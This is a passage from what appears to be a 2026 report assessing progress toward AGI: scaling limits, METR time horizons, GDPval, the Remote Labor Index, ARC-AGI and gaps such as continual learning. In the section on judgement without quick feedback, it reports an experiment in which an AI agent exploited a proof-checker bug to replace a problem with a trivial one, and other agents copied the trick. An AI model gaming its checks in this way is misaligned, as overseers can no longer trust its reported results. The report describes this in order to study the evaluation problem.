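This supports Millidge, but only for small models. Careful filtering may help them more than large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han add that newer designs may have mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing breakdowns that don't occur in small runs. The combined gain Patel and Han found was only about 1.6 times a year, far below Ho's tenfold, so better filtering of web text cannot explain the whole difference. They did not test synthetic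 data or expert-written text, which may explain some of the rest.

Ho thinks scale and data are both important. He points out that capabilities rose in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by data than by scale. If he is right, a slowdown in compute might hurt progress less than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Progress would also depend more on a continuing supply of good data, and the gains might be narrower, because developers choose data for the skills they want to improve.

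### What could end the growth

The amount of text developers train on is growing much faster than people write new text. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens in 2026, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. In the Chinchilla formula, if the amount of training data is fixed, the loss can't fall below a certain level, however large the network. Developers can get more out of existing text by filtering it, but there is a limit to how much they can filter.

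Synthetic data may ease the shortage of training data. Models that train naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. But a model can use extra test-time compute to produce a better answer than usual, and its successor can learn from that answer. Reinforcement learning and simulations also turn compute into new training data. These methods work best where a computer can check the results, so the shortage may last longer in other fields.

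**Electricity and sites.** Data centres need large amounts of power and places to build, and local opposition has become an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. Companies can build elsewhere, and more efficient chips and algorithms reduce the power needed for a given result. But companies have so far spent those savings on larger models, and may continue to do so.

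**Chips.** The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to a 2026 estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, while the largest training runs have grown about 4-fold a year over the past decade. If training runs keep growing faster than total capacity, they will take up an ever larger share of it, leaving a smaller share for serving users and running research experiments. New factories can increase the supply of chips, and developers can get more from each chip with "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

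**Capital.** If a company spent $100 billion on hardware in 2026 and increased its spending 2.5-fold each year, it would spend almost $10 trillion in 2031. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and could pay for the increase if it kept growing that fast. So far, though, investors have provided most of the money, and they may become less willing to do so if customers don't see clear benefits. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

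Capital seems the hardest of the four limits to escape for long, because spending that grows 2.5-fold a year soon exceeds what any economy can pay. This limit would slow progress rather than stop it, because flat spending still buys better chips every year and at least some algorithmic progress would continue.

### Whether scaling has stalled

AI progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, described in the previous section. The record since 2024 therefore does not support the claim that progress has stalled. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models worked best on those three measures. These lines could also have shown a slowdown, since nothing forced the line for reasoning models to be steeper. Several accelerating curves fitted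 nearly as well, so the data don't establish a precise rate.

By September 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. At 6.5 points per natural-log unit of effective compute, a gain of that size would take about 12 times as much effective compute.

The narrower claim that larger pretraining runs no longer bring the gains they used to is harder to judge. Companies have published little about their training compute since 2024, and much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. In some training pipelines, the stages after pretraining now use at least as much compute as pretraining. A slowdown in the gains from pretraining could therefore go unnoticed while models keep improving overall. The Chinchilla formula is also less useful for forecasting than it was, because it covers only pretraining, and companies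 have published few comparable scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

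## How much intelligent work models can do now

The Epoch Capabilities Index can rank models, but its points don't correspond to any amount of work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by the time people need to do them. Other researchers give models samples of paid work and count how often the results meet a professional standard. Models seem much closer to doing most intellectual work on some of these measures than on others.

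### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates a time for tasks that nobody completed.
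2. The model attempts the same tasks, and an automatic check decides whether each attempt succeeded.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points give β ≈ 0.81. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

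The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long the model can keep working. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours.

The first set had only 170 tasks, made up of 66 single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 longer software tasks and seven machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

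### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 passed two hours that August. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

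When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

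The 27 hours isn't directly comparable with the older series, because a model's horizon depends on the tasks. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote that this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours for the kind of software task METR was then using. The November figure is closer to her first guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show that her second guess was wrong.

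Horizons can also be much longer on unusually well-specified work. METR reports that, on the MirrorCode benchmark, agents have completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. In a task like this, the original program shows exactly what the new one has to do.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR also added tasks that a program cannot score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's own research. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

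Models have become better at designing evaluations. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But none of the newer models' designs was useful, which is hard to explain unless METR set the bar lower than it would for an evaluation it meant to run.

These results come from only a few tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. But the weakness had also appeared in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

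### Extending the trend

If horizons grow exponentially, the time needed to get from horizon h₀ to a longer horizon h₁ is

doubling time × log₂(h₁/h₀)

A working month of 167 hours is 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. Counting from November 2026, the two doubling times give these dates:

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
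|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One working year | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon today were half as long, each date would be one doubling later, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate. If growth returned to the older rate, the year-long horizon would arrive 21 months later.

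These dates are rough estimates of when models might complete half of the month-long or year-long projects in a set resembling METR's, if the trend continues. That would perhaps be enough to change how companies do AI research, but the dates are not estimates of when AGI will arrive, because AGI requires a model to match a typical person on most intellectual tasks.

Succeeding half the time is not enough for most jobs. If a plan needs five projects to succeed and each has an independent 50% chance, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. With a good test of success, a user can rerun the model after a failure, and three independent attempts at the same 50% chance would produce at least one success about 88% of the time. Without such a test, somebody has to find out which results are wrong.

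GPT-5's 80% horizon was about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio still held, requiring 80% reliability would delay the dates by about 2.5 doublings, or nine months at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one. The gap seems to be wider on AI companies' own work. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data suggest and 41 times as long as Google's.

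METR's original tasks were cleaner than ordinary work, in ways that METR itself listed. A program could score them all, and the model did not have to deal with other agents. Few tasks required the model to conserve a limited resource or penalized a single mistake, and the environment usually changed only when the model changed it. METR also rated how messy the tasks were. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which he thinks should have been the headline result. Later models are much stronger, but the new judgement tasks suggest that success still depends heavily on the kind of work.

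According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so there was little evidence about longer ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the November set are estimates.

Measuring long time horizons is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people each complete 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Doing the same for 50 year-long tasks would take 100 person-years, and the models would be obsolete before the people finished. Any measurement of a year-long horizon would therefore almost certainly rely on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

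### How much the human times matter

Witkin's main objection is to the people METR timed. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful attempts per task. They were paid by the hour with bonuses for speed, but Witkin argues that most would still have earned more by working slowly. They also lacked the background knowledge an employee would have. On a few problems in METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR hired.

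If the maintainers are the right comparison, and the ratio is the same for short and long tasks, the horizons are 5 to 18 times too long. Correcting this would delay the dates in the table by 8 to 15 months at the faster rate. It would greatly lower the estimate of present ability but only modestly change a forecast several years ahead.

Witkin replies that the error probably isn't the same for all tasks. Background knowledge may save little time on a two-minute task but days on a long one. If so, horizons have grown more slowly than METR's graph shows, and the dates could be much later. Some tasks also had public solutions that models may have seen in training, which could distort the growth trend as well as the horizons themselves.

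A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports the trend more than the length of the horizons. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

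Even if human task times were measured perfectly, some doublings of a model's time horizon would be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the growth before 2025 less impressive, but it matters less for recent growth, because the best models were already past that range and the relationship is close to linear elsewhere.

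There is good evidence that models are improving rapidly at software tasks whose results can be checked, but much weaker evidence that a particular model can do 27 hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Office work: GDPval

OpenAI created GDPval to test models on a wider range of occupations. It covers 44 well-paid occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer, using a price list and the relevant World Health Organization standards. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

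An expert in the field then compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and chooses one or declares a tie, according to Epoch AI. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top official score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

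On this measure, models had caught up with professionals by early 2026. But the result applies only to single, well-defined tasks. Each task comes with the information it requires, so the model doesn't need to know the company's policies or find the right file among thousands. It also can't ask the client what they meant or revise its work after feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect people to delegate more tasks to high-scoring models and spend more of their time planning and checking, but they don't expect the models to replace whole jobs.

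The scoring also treats all defeats alike, whether the model's report was slightly less clear than the professional's or contained a disastrous mistake. Experts may also have rewarded polished formatting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain text tasks, against 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides, although the tasks for each file type may also have differed in difficulty.

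### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects that clients had already paid for. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours, but a few long projects raise the average, and Scale AI gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200.

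The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they find the agent's work at least as good. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that in the first results, in late 2025, Manus had the highest rate at 2.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates for three newer models of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. The best agent's success rate had risen from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year.

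Some of this improvement came from better test conditions. Agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little suitable software. Agents in later tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work and sent it back for revision. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even with a longer time limit and more software. Better models probably account for much of the later gain.

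Most of the work is still below a professional standard. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs looked crude up close. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 made a 3D model that was misshapen and had no textures. Instead of a rendering of that model, it delivered an attractive picture from an image generator.

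AI also has difficulty judging this work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until it matched the human judges' overall success rate for earlier models. The automated judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. It ranked the models in almost the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress, but its scores would have made AI look far more capable than it was.

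### Why the results differ so much

Claude Opus 4.6's results varied widely between benchmarks. In early 2026 it had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks but completed only 4% of RLI projects. It also led on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, but scored only 30%. The APEX-Agents tasks take experts two hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval, where the best model was already winning or tying three-quarters of comparisons.

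| Benchmark | Average human time | What counts as success | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | An expert prefers the model's work or calls a tie | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Another model checks the work against a list of facts | 30% |
| RLI | 29 hours | Human judges find the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 4% |

METR's method relies on longer tasks being harder for models. This is broadly true of software, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), where agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The agents could finish some programming and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music or playtesting a game, which can be quick for someone with the skill. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't imply a 27-hour horizon, or any meaningful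 horizon, across remote work as a whole.

The type of output matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit models trained on text. RLI projects often require an agent to work in graphical programs and notice visual flaws. Many also have several parts, and one bad part can make the whole delivery unacceptable, so an agent can do most of the work well and still rarely complete a project acceptably.

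The benchmarks also differ in how their tasks were chosen. APEX-Agents uses tasks that were revised to make them harder for models, and its folders include irrelevant files that were added on purpose. The RLI includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so it has an unusually large share of design and media work. None of the three benchmarks is a representative sample of the economy, despite GDPval's name, so the scores of 74% and 15.8% don't measure the share of office work that AI can do or of remote jobs that it could take over.

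More representative evidence suggests that progress is broad but incomplete. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that models mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This suggests that progress extends beyond mathematics and programming, though they studied only tasks that language models could plausibly do.

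Even models with high benchmark scores can fall short of an employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though two of them had the highest scores of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Meeting an employee's standard is a higher bar than AGI, however, because these comparisons are with professionals, whereas AGI requires only the ability of a typical person. Most people could not design an engagement ring in 3D or write a legal opinion, so a model can fail at both and still be as capable as they are. But a typical person could become much better at a job after a few months in it. None of these benchmarks tests that ability, because the model starts each task afresh.

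## What current models still lack

Two projects measure how far current models are from general intelligence without using samples of work. One adapts the tests that psychologists give people, and the other uses puzzles and games designed to be new to whoever attempts them.

### A score with ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a somewhat higher standard than matching a typical person. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results tend to correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

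| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 57, 30 points more than GPT-4, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests of that ability include retelling a story some time after reading it and applying a user's earlier corrections without a reminder. GPT-5's total was still the newest result on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues in August 2026, so it no longer describes the best models.

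Adding up the ability scores is also open to question. A model with full marks in nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues more generally that an average lets high scores in some abilities hide the complete lack of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the same model 0.

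*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a different limit. The score covers many domains but doesn't require a model to cope with unfamiliar conditions. The second project tests that ability.

### Puzzles and games that are new to the player

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how many it already has. Each puzzle in his benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

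Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the best scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winning entry in that year's competition solved 24% of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25%.

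ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a handful of possible actions, but no instructions or explanation of how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

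The score depends on efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit for that level. *Schema* (2026) adds that later levels count for more.

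In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave those two models scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. By December the best models had solved the benchmark, at least with the right software around them:

| Model | Standard software | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
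| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard software, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The developers' features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with these features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

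The 99.9% run was still much more expensive than a person. It cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they completed.

Practice on similar material may explain part of such a rapid rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, describes how Google's Gemini 3 solved an older ARC-AGI puzzle. The prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI, yet the model used the benchmark's colour code, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, so it had probably seen many such puzzles in training. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on the successes. The same method would work for games, and outsiders can't tell how much developers used it. But the test games were not public, so a model that had practised on others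 would still have had to work out new rules.

ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress but not proof of AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people do.

### Learning that outlasts a task

Continual learning means continuing to acquire lasting skills and knowledge after training has ended. A model in use can't become good at a job by practising it, because its weights are frozen. This also explains the score of zero for storing memories.

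Continuing to train a model while it is in use doesn't work well. When a network trains only on new material, the changes to its weights can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning also extracts little information from each attempt, and a model trained only on a week of its own work would have few attempts to learn from.

Developers mostly work around the problem by storing experience as text. On ARC-AGI-3, preserving GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning helped more than raising its reasoning effort to the maximum. The model scored 96.7% with its earlier reasoning preserved and no extra effort, but only 62.7% without it at the maximum setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted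 such settings as fair because they are available to all customers and OpenAI had not developed them for the benchmark.

Written notes also work with a much weaker model and limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an open model and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts for each game. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

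But people can finish any of these games in about 20 minutes, and a job lasts for years. Notes contain only what the model identified and could put into words, and a new employee who had to reread a manual before every decision would be slow, however good the manual was. Long inputs also require a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares each token with the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for these comparisons. Genewein and colleagues describe reducing the computation by retrieving only the relevant records or by using network designs whose computation grows in proportion to length.

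Some systems update their weights while solving a problem, a technique called test-time training. A system using it scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 competition, and the 2025 winner used it on ARC-AGI-2. But adapting to one set of puzzles is a much smaller achievement than accumulating skills for months without losing old ones.

Developers can also train the next model on records of what the current one did. Every copy then benefits from a lesson from one copy, which no human workforce can match. But this doesn't happen until the next release, and companies may not want their internal knowledge in a model that their competitors also use.

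Of all the gaps, this one is the most likely to block AGI. A gap blocks AGI if, while it remains, no affordable amount of computing or supporting software can bring a model up to a typical person's level on most intellectual tasks. If an affordable amount can, the gap only makes AGI more expensive. Notes and long inputs are probably enough for tasks that a person can learn in a few days, but the evidence so far doesn't settle whether they are enough for work that takes a person months of practice.

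### How much experience a model needs

DeepSeek's 2026 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 130 million by age 18, so the model's training data was roughly 250,000 times as large. Its sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill) therefore looks much worse than a person's.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a child also learns from sight and touch, and no adult knows as many languages and subjects as the model. It also mixes up two kinds of learning. Pretraining takes an enormous amount of data, but a pretrained model can pick up a new task from very little. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could solve the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

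Small networks can also learn more from limited data than many researchers expected. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the test puzzles, but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a later network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. These networks can only solve such puzzles, so they don't show that a general model could learn from as little data as a child does.

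In most fields, poor sample efficiency makes AGI more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a developer pays for millions of practice attempts once and every copy of the model then has the skill. The problem is more serious where attempts are scarce. If a training batch needs 2,048 attempts, as in the K2 Team's training on office tasks, and each attempt is a year-long project, one batch takes 2,048 years of project work.

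### Judgement without quick feedback

Reinforcement learning has little feedback to learn from when a decision may take years to prove right or wrong, as in choosing a research question, hiring someone or setting a company's strategy. METR's results fit this, since models did far better on software that could be checked than on designing useful evaluations. The technical report for *ARC-AGI-3* states more broadly that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model already knows enough about it and the field provides an exact test of correctness.

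The second condition seems too strict, because rubrics and reward models have made models better at office work and conversation. But a strong learner will find the mistakes in an imperfect check. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents heard about the trick and copied it, although some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

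Genewein and colleagues call the wider difficulty the evaluation problem. To keep improving AI beyond human level, developers need tests that measure general ability, give frequent feedback and don't depend on people already knowing the answers. One option is to have AI generate the tests. Another is to reward open-ended success, such as scientific progress, but that feedback is rare and noisy.

People also learn judgement from slow feedback, and many never develop very good judgement. An AI could therefore match a typical person without solving this problem. The problem is a bigger obstacle to ASI, which has to outperform whole fields of experts at choosing what to work on.

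### Forming new concepts

Models learn mainly from what people have written, so they receive ideas such as force, cause and probability ready-made. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes that this creates an "abstraction barrier", where AI might use superhuman speed and memory to combine human concepts but be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations.

Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual number of tokens, but with text limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation.

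They are probably right, but no individual from that period could have done it either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took many people more than two centuries, with improving instruments. A fair test would give a large group of models the same opportunity to build instruments, run experiments and pass on results. The thought experiment is also about pretraining, but current models then learn by trial and error, the method AlphaZero used to surpass human players.

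Lerchner makes the more radical argument that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect physical reality to symbols. Someone who doesn't accept this view of experience can still worry that training on human text gives a model little practice at making its own concepts.

The games provide some evidence about that weaker version. GPT-6 Astra turned what it saw into a compact notation of its own, in which "retract10 to2" was one step in a plan. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. It discovered how unfamiliar environments worked, but described them with concepts it already had, such as rotation, length and patrols. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions that a model as efficient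 as people may not have formed the same abstractions.

ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. The 2026 proofs of famous open problems are also relevant, though a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

An abstraction barrier could prevent a single system from becoming superintelligent, but it would not prevent AGI, since a typical person doesn't invent fundamental concepts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large collective might still become superintelligent, but that works only if many copies can do together what none can do alone.

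### Seeing and acting in the physical world

Neither benchmark measures physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch to test only mental abilities, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based so that quick reactions don't matter. Vision is one of the ten parts of the Hendrycks score, and GPT-5 got 4 out of 10 points for it. Weak vision also makes models worse at computer work, as the misshapen 3D models in the Remote Labor Index showed.

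Robots are harder to train than chatbots because nobody has recorded human movement on the scale of written text. Practice is also slow, since a robot can't try to pick up a glass a million times in an afternoon. Simulation avoids both problems where it is accurate enough. DeepMind, for example, trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks in a simulated world. But Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely simulate a new organism or the weather far ahead.

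They also describe an "embodied bottleneck". An AI may think of a new physical theory in seconds, but testing it takes as long as the chemical reaction or the growth of the organism. This limits the speed of empirical science, even for a system with excellent robots. The bottleneck doesn't rule out AGI, which is defined by intellectual tasks, but an AGI that could not cook or repair a pipe would still leave a great deal of work to people.

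### Whether deep learning is enough

Nearly every system in this section relies on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe, with its frozen weights, will not reach AGI unchanged. But they classify continual learning and better memory as extensions of the recipe, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training method. Critics of deep learning generally think extensions won't be enough.

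Yann LeCun wants AI to learn world models, which predict how a situation would change after each possible action. A system with a world model can plan by comparing the predicted results. LeCun argues that predicting text is a poor way to learn one, because people never write down most of what they know about the physical world.

He also made a more specific argument in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreparably off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

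(1 − e)ⁿ

A model with a one in 10,000 chance of making a mistake on each token has a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake, and a 0.005% chance of writing 100,000. If every mistake were final, models would fail at almost every long task. But reasoning models often notice their mistakes and go back, and the length of tasks models can complete has kept growing. The calculation still applies to mistakes that nobody notices or that can't be undone.

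GPT-6 Astra, a language model that doesn't use LeCun's proposed design, also wrote notes on the games that amount to simple world models. This is evidence against the strongest version of his view, but it is weaker evidence about the continuous, partly hidden physical world that concerns him most.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Genewein and colleagues mention a technical problem with such imitation. If doctors prescribed a drug after seeing symptoms they didn't write down, a model trained on their records may prescribe the drug and then treat its own prescription as a sign that the patient has the disease the drug treats.

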